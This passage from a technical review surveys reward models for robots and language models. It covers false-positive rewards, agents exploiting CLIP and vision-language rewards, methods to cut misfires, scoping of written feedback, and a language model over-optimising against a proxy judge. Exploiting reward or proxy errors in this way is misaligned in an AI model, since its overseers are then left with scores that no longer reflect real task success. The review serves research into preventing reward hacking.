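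However, putting the frames of a successful recording in the right order isn't enough to make a reward useful. In Robometer's simulated experiment, the version with only progress labels had a VOC of 0.96 and the full version 0.98. But the full version was much better at ranking good attempts above bad ones (0.92 against 0.63), and policies learned faster with it. Similarly, in Xu and colleagues' tests, adding earlier frames raised the model's average VOC only from 0.967 to 0.986, while the real arm's insertions rose from 50 to 71. When nearly every model has a VOC above 0.95, models a few hundredths apart can differ greatly in usefulness.

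Held-out accuracy is thus most informative when the recordings include the kinds of failure a learning policy will produce and the measure compares failures with successes. For the owner's remark, the recordings would have to show coffee crossing the bedroom carpet and a dry towel crossing the rug. Given the instruction "bring me the coffee", a progress model would probably score the coffee recording by whether the cup arrived. Liang and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in Robometer, which they didn't train to predict safety-critical states. They suggest adding a separate output trained on safety labels. In this flat, getting those labels would mean asking the owner about the carpet.

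## Stress tests: wrong rewards and what policies do with them

A reward model's error rate can rise during training because the robot learns to visit the states that are rewarded, including those rewarded by mistake. Suppose the coffee robot's delivery detector makes the mistake described earlier, and fires when the robot leaves the cup on the arm of the sofa as well as when it hands the cup to its owner. At first the robot wanders, so 1 attempt in 100 ends at the owner's hand and 1 in 100 at the armrest. If the armrest is a few steps closer, perhaps 90 attempts in 100 will end there after enough training. The detector's error rate will then have risen from 1% to 90%, even though the detector itself hasn't changed.

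A *false positive reward* is a reward for behaviour that does not do what the person asked. A *false negative* is a success that earns no reward. If the detector misses deliveries from the window side, the robot isn't rewarded for approaching from there, but it can still learn to approach from the door, and then the error no longer matters. A false positive matters more as training goes on, because the robot learns to repeat the behaviour that earns it.

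### When successes are rare

Early in training, even a low rate of misfires is expensive. Suppose 1 visited state in 200 deserves a reward. A lenient detector catches 90% of these and misfires on 5% of the rest, while a strict one catches 60% and misfires on 0.1%. Over 20,000 visited states, of which 100 deserve a reward, they give:

| Detector | Deserved rewards | Undeserved rewards | Share deserved |
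|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 | 995 | 8% |
| Strict | 60 | 20 | 75% |

The lenient detector would score higher on a typical held-out test. On recordings that are half successes and half failures, it is right 92.5% of the time, compared with 80% for the strict detector. In training, though, about 11 of every 12 rewards from the lenient detector go to the wrong behaviour.

The same arithmetic gives a better result for a robot that is already competent. If half the states it visited deserved a reward, 95% of the lenient detector's rewards would be deserved. This may partly explain why imperfect reward models could still improve policies that had first learned from demonstrations. However, the calculation assumes that the detector wrongly rewards 5% of undeserving states wherever the robot goes, and the armrest example shows how training can raise that rate.

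### Pairs that should score low

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies these errors under controlled conditions. Its rewards come from CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into vectors, or lists of numbers. The reward is the cosine similarity between the vector for the agent's behaviour and the vector for an instruction, which is high when the two point in nearly the same direction.

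An expert writes a walkthrough of the game as a list of instructions. At each step, the program scores how similar the agent's play is to the current instruction and adds that score to the task reward. When the scores for an instruction add up to 2, the program moves on to the next one. An agent that scores 0.4 a step for doing roughly the right thing therefore moves on after five steps, whether or not it has carried out the instruction.

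The researchers tested two such reward models. Pixl2R uses only the latest image, and ELLM- uses a stretch of recent play. They fine-tuned both on expert play with matching instructions, then altered matching pairs in several ways:

- They played the recording backwards.
- They negated the instruction, so that "do" became "do not do".
- They joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order of either the recordings or the instructions.
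- They joined two pairs in the same way, then removed half of the recording or half of the instruction.

The models gave high scores to the altered pairs, even though the fine-tuning had included similar pairs as counterexamples. Huang and colleagues explain that cosine similarity responds to shared words more than to outcomes, so "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" come out nearly alike. (One alteration is a poor test. If the researchers remove the second half of the instruction, the agent has still done everything that remains, so a high score is reasonable.)

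Given the negation result, a program that used this kind of reward for a spoken correction such as "Not over the rug with that" could reward the robot for carrying coffee over the rug.

### Where the rewards went

To see whether such errors occur in training, the researchers mapped where agents collected their rewards. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to grab a key and get out, it received rewards over large parts of the room, including for falling off cliffs. In games without a fixed camera, they counted the steps between each reward and the agent reaching the goal, and found that many rewards came too early. In Minigrid, a set of grid worlds, many also came late or not at all, probably because CLIP had learned from photographs and Minigrid consists of simple shapes.

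The researchers then compared the language rewards with DEIR, which gives a bonus for reaching new situations and uses no language. Crafter, the third game, is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The score combines the success rates on all the instructions:

| Reward added to the task reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
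| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents did no better with language rewards than with no extra reward, and in two of the games they did much worse. The Crafter result is partly due to the walkthrough, which gave the steps to a diamond in a fixed order and didn't cover what to do when zombies attack.

Huang and colleagues point out that the earlier successes, which these results seem to contradict, came from easier settings. Goyal and colleagues reported gains on separate sub-tasks of Montezuma's Revenge, but the agent struggled with the full game. The original ELLM did well in a version of Crafter that had fewer observations and actions and relied on the game's internal data and ready-made sequences of moves. In the unmodified game, it did no better than agents with only a novelty bonus.

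High accuracy on held-out pairs didn't prevent the failures either. For Crafter, the researchers report a precision of 0.98, meaning that 98% of the rewards on the validation set were deserved. But precision depends on how common successes are. Suppose half the validation pairs were matches and the model recognised 97% of them. It would then wrongly reward about 2% of the other pairs, and if only 1 state in 200 deserved a reward, 20% of its rewards would be deserved. The 0.98 may also be too high, because the reported recall of 0.97 and F1 score of 0.85 imply a precision of about 0.76 under the usual definitions.

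### One kind of error at a time

A real reward model produces false negatives and false positives at once, so Huang and colleagues built a perfect one from the game's internal data and added each kind of error separately. To create false negatives, they removed x% of the rewarded states. To create false positives, they kept every proper reward and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at places covering x% of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more than the false negatives did.

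This comparison favours their hypothesis, because x% of a map is usually far more places than x% of the subgoals. With 10 subgoals and 1,000 places on the map, setting x to 20 would remove two rewards and add 200.

A further experiment in Montezuma's Revenge is easier to interpret. The agent had to leave through a particular door, and some agents received a novelty bonus called RND. In the table, learning speed is the area under the curve of reward over training, so a higher number means that the agent succeeded earlier:

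| Rewards besides the task reward | Agents that reached the exit | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Perfect subgoal rewards | 100% | 0.287 |
| Novelty bonus | 100% | 0.550 |
| Novelty bonus, perfect subgoal rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
| Novelty bonus, subgoal rewards plus small rewards for coming close | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Novelty bonus, subgoal rewards in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

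An agent rewarded for coming close to a subgoal can get that reward while falling off a cliff. When the reward didn't depend on the order of the instructions, the agent kept trying to carry out the last one, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key that opens it. The novelty bonus wasn't enough to stop this.

The researchers treat the agent with only the novelty bonus as a case of complete false negatives, since it gets no subgoal rewards. It did far better than the agents with false positives, which supports the researchers' claim that false positives are worse. But without the novelty bonus, removing every subgoal reward lowers success from 100% to 0%, the worst possible result. False negatives do little harm only if the agent has another way to find the goal.

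The table also shows that correct advice can lead an agent along an indirect route. The agent with only the novelty bonus learned faster than the one with only perfect subgoal rewards because it discovered it could jump straight to a rope. The expert's instructions sent the other agent around by a ladder and a conveyor belt.

### Why over-estimates do more damage

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, in which they treat the language reward as an estimate h(s) of the best return the agent can get from state s. If the only task reward is 1 at the goal and the goal is n steps away, that return is roughly γⁿ. With γ = 0.95, an agent that is 20 steps from the exit because it still has to fetch the key is in a state with a value of 0.36. If a false positive indicates that the agent already has the key, the exit seems to be 5 steps away and the estimated value is 0.77.

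They then use a result by Cheng and colleagues (2021), which limits how much reward the agent can lose by relying on h. Leaving out the discounts, the limit is proportional to

Σ [V\*(s) − h(s)] along the best policy's path + Σ [h(s) − Ṽ\*(s)] along the agent's own path

Here V\* is the best return under the task reward, and Ṽ\* is the best return once the program has added the language reward. Underestimates increase the sum along the best policy's path, which stays the same throughout training, while overestimates increase the sum along the agent's own path. The agent picks its path by looking for high values of h, so it can visit one overestimated state after another, and the researchers find no simple limit on the total.

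The estimate h is *pessimistic* if every state has an action whose reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state is at least h(s). In that case, the sum along the agent's own path can't be positive. Overestimating a single state can break this condition.

The argument explains the armrest well, but it proves less than the paper claims. According to the theorem, false negatives don't change the limit, but lower estimates do raise the sum along the best policy's path. A higher limit also doesn't prove that learning will be slower. Potential-based shaping partly protects against over-estimates because it keeps the best policy unchanged, but the agent can still waste a lot of training on over-estimated states.

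### A reward that pays once

The remedy in the paper, called BiMI, pays for each instruction once, when the similarity passes a threshold q, and then moves on to the next instruction. This alone stops an agent from collecting many small rewards for nearly doing something. BiMI also pays less for instructions that the model recognises suspiciously often:

reward = max(1 − p(l), 0) if the similarity is at least q, and 0 otherwise

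Here p(l) is the share of steps in the previous round of training on which the model marked instruction l as fulfilled. If it marked "climb the ladder" as fulfilled on 60% of steps, the reward for that instruction is 0.4; at 2% of steps, the reward is 0.98. The subtraction is a simplified form of *mutual information*, which measures how much the agent's behaviour reveals about which instruction it is following. It lowers the reward for a signal that is nearly always on, because such a signal reveals little.

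The researchers describe a threshold that at least 90% of genuine matches should pass. They set it using matching pairs only, so it limits missed successes directly but guarantees nothing about misfires, and the earlier calculation shows that misfires matter most when success is rare. (The printed procedure takes the 90th percentile of the matching scores, which only one match in ten would pass. The reported recall of 0.97 suggests that the program used a lower value.)

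With BiMI, the score for Pixl2R rose from 12.4 to 37.5 in Minigrid and from 0.142 to 0.162 in Montezuma. In Crafter it fell from 9.4 to 8.0, because the agent has to drink water repeatedly to survive, and the subtraction penalises frequent events. The one-off reward without the subtraction raised the Crafter score to 10.7.

These gains look smaller when compared with the results of agents that had no language reward. BiMI with the novelty bonus scored 57.7 in Minigrid, against 55.5 for the bonus alone, but only 11.0 in Crafter, against 19.7. The language reward clearly helped only in Montezuma, where the score was 0.267 with it and 0.174 without. The agents were still far from finishing that game. They trained for 8 million frames, and mastering it takes about a billion.

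### One clean result and one ruined policy

A year earlier, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, had trained agents on CLIP rewards and seen no reward hacking within their training budget. The agents received no task reward and had to find, lift or place objects in a simulated house, or open apps on an Android device. The true reward rose along with the CLIP reward.

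In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model at every step whether a robot arm had fitted a nut onto a peg. Over five training runs, the agents collected more and more reward but never completed the task.

| | Baumli and colleagues | Gumbsch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | CLIP, up to 1.4 billion parameters | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters |
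| Task | one visible goal, such as finding an object | fitting a nut onto a peg |
| Question | does the image fit this goal better than other goals? | is the task complete? |
| After a reward | the attempt ends | the attempt continues |

Model size doesn't explain the difference. Baumli and colleagues found that larger versions of CLIP gave more accurate rewards and better agents, but the model that failed is larger than any of theirs. Gumbsch and colleagues also tried a 32-billion-parameter version on two other tasks, and it led to similar or worse policies.

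The way of asking seems more important. The CLIP agents earned a reward only if

p = exp(similarity to the goal / τ) / Σ exp(similarity to each goal on a list / τ)

was above a threshold, where τ controls how sharply the formula separates close scores. Suppose the goal is to lift the red mug and the robot lifts the blue one. If the scaled similarities are 4 for "red mug", 5 for "blue mug" and 1 for "book", p is 0.27 for the red mug, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the reward. With the similarity alone, as in Pixl2R, the robot would get four fifths of what it could earn for the blue mug. The comparison helps only with mistakes on the list, however. The researchers used goals that they knew the agent could achieve, and nobody would think of listing "coffee on the armrest".

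Ending the attempt also helps, because the agent can't keep collecting the same undeserved reward, but it still has an incentive to reach that reward quickly. This is how the robot with RoboReward learned to pick up the wrong object. Asking the model at every step makes an undeserved reward more likely. On clips from demonstrations of the nut task, the model misfired on 5.3% of unfinished states. If misfires were independent, more than 99% of 100-step attempts would contain at least one.

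The nut detector also recognised only 0.6% of finished states, so it was about nine times as likely to fire on a failure as on a success. Its false positives gave the agents something wrong to learn, and the agents would have learned little from a real success because the detector would rarely have rewarded it.

Training length may also have mattered, since a policy needs time to find a reward's errors, and Baumli and colleagues limit their claim to their own budget. But errors can show up early, as Huang and colleagues saw language rewards do harm within a million frames. Easy tasks probably helped too, because an agent that often finds the right object by chance gets more correct rewards from the start. The definition of a clean result also matters. It requires only that the true reward not fall while the CLIP reward rises, so a true reward stuck at zero, as in the nut task, wouldn't count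 as a fall. No experiment has tried both ways of asking on the same task, so these explanations are guesses, though the list and the single reward per attempt seem the most likely.

### Rewriting the question

Gumbsch and colleagues then repaired their detector without retraining it. Their method, Demo2Reward, uses a few successful demonstrations in which a person marked when the task was complete.

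1. The program cuts each demonstration into clips, one ending at each step, so most clips show an unfinished task.
2. The detector judges every clip using the current instruction.
3. A second vision-language model receives a demonstration, the error rates and five clips that the detector got wrong, and rewrites the instruction.
4. The program keeps the new wording if it improves the score, and repeats this 100 times.

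The score is the share of unfinished clips judged correctly plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips judged correctly. Removing one percentage point of false positives therefore raises the score as much as going from recognising no successes to recognising all of them. An instruction that makes the detector always answer no scores 1.00, while a perfect one scores 1.01. To avoid getting stuck on "always no", the researchers ran the search ten times and kept the best result.

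| Task | False positives, before → after | Successes recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Fit a nut onto a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut onto a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

In the main experiments, the policies started from demonstrations and the detector checked for success once, at the end of each attempt. Policies trained with the rewritten instructions did better than those trained with the originals, by up to 40% on one set of tasks. For the square nut, the rewritten instructions made the detector recognise four fifths fewer successes but eliminated its 1.4% false positive rate, and the policy still improved. For the stick, the detector never reported a success with the original instructions, so the improvement came from recognising successes.

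The search found zero false positives on the same clips it used to choose the wording. Those clips all come from three successful demonstrations per task, so they don't show the mistakes a learning robot makes. Some instructions also depend on incidental details of the scene. One requires a small green dot near the coffee machine, and another calls a blue stick red because the model tends to describe it that way. The researchers acknowledge that an instruction could stop working if the camera view or the lighting changed.

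The method did work on a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-built measure of success. The new wording came from ten demonstrations, and the comparison averages three training runs.

### Demanding more confidence

A simpler way to reduce false positives is to reward only confident answers. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generates videos of what a robot might do, uses a vision-language model to pick out the successes, and trains the robot to imitate them. When asked for a plain yes or no on 40 hand-labelled attempts, the model accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the examples it would have passed on to the robot were failures.

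They now accept an attempt only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, and they report that this substantially reduced the false positives. But the stricter threshold misses more successes. It can't recover the 7 of 22 (32%) that the plain answer already missed, and it also rejects every success that the model accepts with less confidence.

In this system, a missed success matters little because the program can generate another video, and it made 500 for each type of task in each round. On a real robot, a missed success wastes an attempt that someone had to set up and supervise. The misses can also follow a pattern. If the model never assigns high confidence to circles drawn clockwise, the robot will get no clockwise examples, however many videos the program makes.

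The robot's average success rate over five types of task rose from 46.0% to 86.8% after two rounds, compared with 75.2% when it imitated only its real successes. Guo and colleagues didn't train a robot without the threshold, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the threshold.

### When the detector has to catch a mistake

A strict threshold can let violations go unpunished when the detector is used to apply penalties. After the owner says "Not over the rug with that", the program has to detect forbidden crossings and subtract reward for them. If it misses one, the robot keeps reward it should have lost, which has the same effect as a false positive reward. Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability that carrying coffee over the bedroom carpet breaks the owner's rule. A program that requires 80% confidence will apply no penalty, and if the carpet is the quickest way to the sofa,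 training will teach the robot to cross it every time.

Penalties therefore need a lower probability threshold than rewards. If a detour lowers the total reward by 1 and crossing a forbidden floor lowers it by 10, as in the example about clarifying questions, the robot should go around any floor with more than a 10% chance of being forbidden.

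## Training language models on written feedback

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who tells a chat model, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." She could mean only those emails (reading A), any message to her boss (B) or everything she writes at work (C). The three readings agree about the next email to the boss but disagree about a chat message to the boss and an email to a client, much as the readings of the rug remark did about the towel and the carpet.

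For a language model, the prompt is part of the state. No comment covered prompts like the client email, so that email is an unseen state. A state can also be unseen because the answer is new. After a few hundred training updates, the model may write stories or emails unlike any that a person has judged. In both cases, a comment on a few answers has to change the other answers it applies to and leave the rest alone.

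### What happens to the words

Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much of a comment they keep, from those that put the whole comment in the model's input during training to those that reduce it to a single score or a judgment that one answer is better than another.

Stephan and colleagues turn each comment into pairs of better and worse answers. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) uses comments to improve a reward model. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains the model directly on the comments, without a reward. Because a language model can process comments as text, nobody has to parse them into labels for squares, as the grid experiment required.

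Tayal and colleagues trace the short history of training directly on comments. In imitation learning from language feedback, by Scheurer and colleagues (2023), a model revises an answer to follow a comment, then trains to produce the revised answer directly, with the comment left out of the training input. ALT, by Lloret and colleagues (2024), keeps the comment in the input so that the model can learn how corrections follow from comments. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may also learn to obey comments that are wrong.

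### Comments applied too widely

*RLVF* seems to be the first paper to directly measure how much training on a comment changes a model's responses to prompts the comment wasn't meant for. Stephan and colleagues collected 100 comments, half written by them and half by GPT-4, that should each apply only in some situations. For example, one comment is that the model should answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. Their method, C3PO, builds a training set from each comment as follows.

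1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts where the comment might matter.
2. In each category, GPT-4 writes *in-scope* prompts, where the comment applies, and *near-scope* prompts, which look similar but should get the usual answer. A request for a queue class in Python is in scope. A question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing is near-scope.
3. The program adds *out-of-scope* prompts from an existing collection, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.
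4. The model answers every prompt without the comment. For the in-scope prompts, it then revises its answer to follow the comment.

Training pushes the model in two directions at once:

loss = preference loss (in-scope) + λ₁ · copying loss (out-of-scope) + λ₂ · copying loss (near-scope)

The preference loss comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. This loss makes the revised answer more likely than the original. The copying losses train the model to keep giving its original answers to the other prompts, and the λs set the weight of these losses.

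No reward model appears here, but the pairs imply a reward. Stephan and colleagues show that it is

r(x, y) = log [π⁺(y|x) / π⁻(y|x)]

where π⁻ is the original model and π⁺ is the same model when it revises with the comment in front of it. Suppose the original model writes a plain email to the boss with probability 0.3, and the revising model does so with probability 0.9. Treating all plain emails as one answer, the reward for a plain email is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the reward for one with emojis is ln(0.1/0.7), or about −1.9. Nobody had to choose a number, which was a problem with the rug. But the number reflects how strongly the model reacts to the comment, not how much the user minds emojis.

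Stephan and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B, a small model, and compared it with several simpler methods. A positive score on in-scope prompts means that the new answers follow the comment better than the original model's answers did, with 1 as the maximum. On the other prompts, the score is the average size of the change, so 0 is best:

| Method | In-scope: follows the comment | Other prompts: size of change |
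|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Comment in the prompt, model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitating revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Imitating revised answers, copying originals elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference loss only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the comment in the prompt made the model follow it most closely but also caused a great deal of spillover, even though the prompt told the model to apply the comment only where it was relevant. By comparison, C3PO reduced adherence by about a sixth and spillover by about 70%. The copying losses limited spillover, and without them the model also followed the comment less well where it did apply. A stricter version of these losses, which made the model match the original model's probabilities for every next word, substantially reduced adherence.

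Whether C3PO's trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the user values obeying the comment relative to leaving other answers alone. Stephan and colleagues weight the two equally, and C3PO then comes out clearly ahead. Putting the comment in the prompt would be better if obeying it mattered more than about three times as much, as it might to someone whose boss hates emojis.

A bigger limitation is that GPT-4 determined what was in scope. It wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts for both training and testing, and it judged most of the answers, though simple rules could judge those for 14 comments. If the user meant reading C but GPT-4's prompts followed reading A, C3PO would train the model to keep using emojis in emails to clients, and this would count as a success in the test. The test prompts also come from the same categories as the training prompts, so the experiment provides little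 evidence about kinds of prompt that GPT-4 didn't list.

To handle more than one comment, Stephan and colleagues trained a separate set of small weight changes for each comment and added two sets together. Across ten pairs of comments, the combined model followed the feedback almost as well as models trained on a single comment, and was hardly more likely to apply it where it didn't belong. The researchers left longer series of comments for future work.

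### Do stronger models judge scope better?

Two later benchmarks test newer models for the same failure. Both put the user's preferences in the prompt instead of training the model on them, so they correspond to the first row of the table above.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a memory of each user's facts and preferences, such as a liking for jokes or emojis, and asked them to write formal messages, for example to a tax official. People had labelled which preferences suited which message. The models applied between 38% and 86% of the unsuitable preferences. The lowest rate came from an old 7-billion-parameter model that also often ignored suitable preferences. Among the stronger models, GPT-5.2 did best, applying 41% of unsuitable preferences and 87% of suitable ones. Turning on reasoning made models apply more of both.

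Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as rules that hold everywhere, but their test of a stricter prompt suggests this behavior is easier to change than their conclusion implies. When the prompt told Gemini 3 Pro to leave out unsuitable preferences, its error rate fell from 86% to 13%, while its use of suitable ones fell only from 89% to 85%. The model could evidently tell the two apart quite well. GPT-5.2's error rate fell less, from 41% to 22%.

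Jokes in a letter to a tax official are an easy case. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests harder ones, where whether a preference applies depends on the situation. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the preference and the request the same but changes the situation, so that the preference fits only one version. In one pair, a user who accepts only hand-brewed, single-origin coffee wants advice on ordering at a market stall. In one version, the user's prepaid wristband covers only coffee from the urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when it was given four replies to choose from, but when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

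The same gap appeared in all eight models, including GPT-6 Astra. Most models got both versions right in 54% to 66% of pairs when choosing from a list, but in only 4% to 18% when writing freely. In 71% to 92% of the free-writing pairs, they applied the preference in both versions. A stricter prompt helped GPT-6 Astra, but it still applied the preference in both versions of 54% of pairs. The judge was another language model that counted even implicit use of a preference, so some of these cases may be mild.

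These results matter for C3PO because it relies on a language model to judge where a comment applies. It asks for this judgement explicitly, by having GPT-4 write prompts where the comment shouldn't apply. This is closer to choosing from a list than to writing freely, so it is probably the better way to use a model. But even when choosing, the best model in *PairPref* failed on a third of the pairs. A check for relevance wouldn't help much either. The urn coffee, for example, is relevant to someone's taste in coffee, and a classifier that saw only the preference and the request recommended using the preference in both versions 99% of the time.

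### Fresh comments as the answers change

C3PO generates its training data once, from the original model's answers. Ye and Benton address the other kind of unseen state, answers that appear only because training changes the model. They assume an expert who can judge any answer well but has time to judge only a few of those produced during training. A proxy model therefore scores the answers, and the expert's comments occasionally correct the proxy.

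They tried this on two tasks:

| | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Task | write a 1,000-word story on a given topic | plan the best first experiment for a proposal in AI alignment research |
| Model in training, and starting point for the proxy | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Prompts for training and testing | 500 and 150 | about 300 and 60 |

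The expert writes a detailed critique and then a score out of 100. Training uses a form of GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt and makes the better ones more likely. An answer's *advantage* is how far its score is above or below the average for the answers to the same prompt.

If the expert's score drives training directly, it rises by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but this takes on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. Ye and Benton use it as the ceiling and report each method's result as the share of the gap it recovers:

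share recovered = (expert score after training − score before) / (ceiling − score before)

In one version of their method, the expert's comments go into the proxy's instructions. The numbers here are for stories:

1. The current model writes new stories, and the expert critiques and scores them.
2. A strong language model turns ten of the critiques into a *rubric*, a detailed marking guide for the proxy. It writes 20 rubrics, and the program keeps the three that agree best with the expert on 800 stories.
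3. The model trains for 50 steps on the proxy's scores under those rubrics.
4. The expert scores 100 new stories. If the average has fallen by at least one standard deviation, the model has over-optimised: it is now getting better at pleasing the proxy and worse at the task. The process then returns to step 1. Otherwise, it returns to step 3.

The checks in step 4 matter because over-optimisation proved hard to reverse. They also require many expert judgements. A full run used about 3,000, mostly to check progress and choose between rubrics rather than to write the rubrics.

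The other version updates the proxy's weights by training it on several thousand answers to reproduce the expert's full written judgement, including both the critique and the score. Every few hundred steps, the expert judges a new batch of answers from the current model, and the proxy trains again.

### How much of the gap each method recovered

| Proxy | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, plans |
|---|---|---|
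| Uncorrected | 8% | 39% |
| With rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on written judgements, smaller batches | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on written judgements, larger batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Even the uncorrected proxy benefited from the expert's scores, which Ye and Benton used to find the point just before performance fell. Rubrics raised the gain from about 3 points to 14 for stories but didn't help at all for plans. The 39% and 35% for plans are both gains of 6 to 7 points, so the difference between them is negligible. Haiku 4.5 may already have had most of the information a rubric could add.

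Nearly all the gain in the expert's score from rubrics came in the first round. Ye and Benton suspect that a proxy becomes harder to correct by changing its instructions once a model has trained against it. Showing the proxy complete examples of the expert's marking worked worse than rubrics, unless each story topic had its own examples, which recovered about 35%. Picking the answers on which the proxy was least certain, or disagreed most with the expert, was no better than picking at random.

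Fine-tuning worked much better, but only after a first batch of thousands of judgements. With a small number, it made the proxy agree less with the expert. Going by the figure of 20 times fewer, the version for stories that used the fewest judgements needed around 7,500. At ten minutes per critique, that would take a person 1,250 hours.

Ye and Benton also ran the retraining test, which no one seems to have tried on robot reward networks trained alongside a policy. For each round, they trained a new story writer from scratch on that round's fine-tuned proxy. The new model recovered the whole gap with the proxies from the second and third rounds, but not with the one from the first. All the proxies agreed about equally well with the expert on stories from the untrained model, so a held-out test on those stories would not have distinguished them. The later proxies did better after several hundred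 training steps, because they had trained on comments about the kind of story a model writes by then.

For comparison, Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict the expert's scores without the critiques, using as many stories as in the larger batches above. In every round, the story writer over-optimised against this proxy within 200 steps. New scores restored the proxy's agreement with the expert each time, but it soon collapsed again.

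### Advantage correlation

Ye and Benton wanted to know how good a proxy is without running the whole training. They measured *advantage correlation*, which shows whether the proxy and the expert prefer the same answers to a prompt:

ρ = average over prompts of [ mean(A_expert · A_proxy) / (σ(A_expert) · σ(A_proxy)) ]

Here A is the advantage under each judge and σ is its standard deviation. The value is 1 if the two judges agree perfectly about which answers are better and by how much, and 0 if their preferences are unrelated.

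The measure rests on a simple approximation. Suppose one step of training changes the probability π(y) of an answer y in proportion to its advantage under the proxy:

change in π(y) ≈ η · π(y) · A_proxy(y)

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying each change by the expert's score and adding up gives

change in the expert's average ≈ η · mean(R_expert · A_proxy)

where R_expert is the expert's score. This is positive whenever the correlation is, if there is only one prompt. So a positive correlation should mean that training on the proxy improves the answers in the expert's eyes.

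In practice it sometimes didn't. An invented case shows how that can happen:

| Story | Share at the start | Expert's score | Proxy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.5% | 70 | 70 |
| Weak | 49.5% | 50 | 50 |
| Rambling | 1% | 20 | 90 |

The correlation is 0.78 because the judges agree about 99 stories in 100. Training makes good and rambling stories more common, but rambling ones increase fastest because the proxy rates them highest. Once only good and rambling stories are left, the correlation is −1. The expert's average rating rises a little at first, then falls towards 20. The correlation is measured on the model's current answers, and training shifts the model towards answers the proxy overrates.

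Ye and Benton saw much the same in their runs. Correlation fell during training, and it fell faster for proxies that were easier to over-optimise. In later rounds with rubrics, it was sometimes positive while the expert's score was dropping. A related estimate, computed from the training updates, nearly always predicted improvement, even during a decline. Ye and Benton suggest that bad changes can be much more abrupt than good ones. A model may suddenly start to write incoherently or at great length, and a formula that assumes small steps doesn't account for this.

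The measure is still useful for choosing between similar proxies, since rubrics with a higher correlation usually led to better stories. It is less reliable for comparing different methods, because some prompts with marking examples had a high correlation, yet the model over-optimised against them faster than against rubrics. Measuring it properly also takes on the order of a thousand expert judgements.

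### An expert who never gets tired

The expert in both tasks was a language model, which Ye and Benton acknowledge simplifies what real experts want. Its scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points, so it wasn't perfectly consistent, but it wrote a long, structured critique every time. A person who has read 50 stories about lighthouses might just write "no more lighthouses". The expert's score is also the measure of success, so the results show that the stories improved by Opus 4.1's standards, not that people liked them more.

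The experiments covered only two tasks and two models, with one or two runs per method, because each run is expensive. Ye and Benton say that results differed more between methods than between runs, though runs with identical data still varied noticeably. The gap between 8% and 80% is surely real. They don't draw any conclusion from the gap between 35% and 39%, and I wouldn't either.

They also didn't measure spillover. If the expert objects to a cliché in a love story, a proxy may start to mark down the same phrase in a parody, where it belongs. The expert could correct that in later comments, but only if the batch included a parody.

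### Training without a score

Luo and colleagues argue that training on comments doesn't require turning them into scores. Their *feedback-conditional policy* learns which answers go with which comments. Each training example has the comment first, then the question, then the answer that received the comment. After training, the program puts praise in the comment's place, and the model writes an answer that would deserve it.

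The model they aim for follows Bayes' rule:

π(answer | question, comment) ∝ π_ref(answer | question) × P(comment | question, answer)

where π_ref is the original model. Suppose it gives a correct but wordy answer 70% of the time, a correct and concise one 10% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. A reviewer would write "correct and concise" about these with probabilities of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.01. If the program asks for an answer that fits this comment, the concise answer's probability rises from 10% to 62%, and the wrong answer's falls to 2%.

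After this first stage, the model answers new questions with praise in its prompt. A reviewer comments on each answer, and the model trains on the answer paired with that comment. If the prompt said "correct and concise" but the reviewer calls the answer "concise but wrong", the model learns to link the answer to the reviewer's comment.

Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way, with GPT-5-nano as the reviewer. They compared it with GRPO, which used scores from the same reviewer:

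| Training | Five mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| GRPO on scores | 38.4% | 43.9% |
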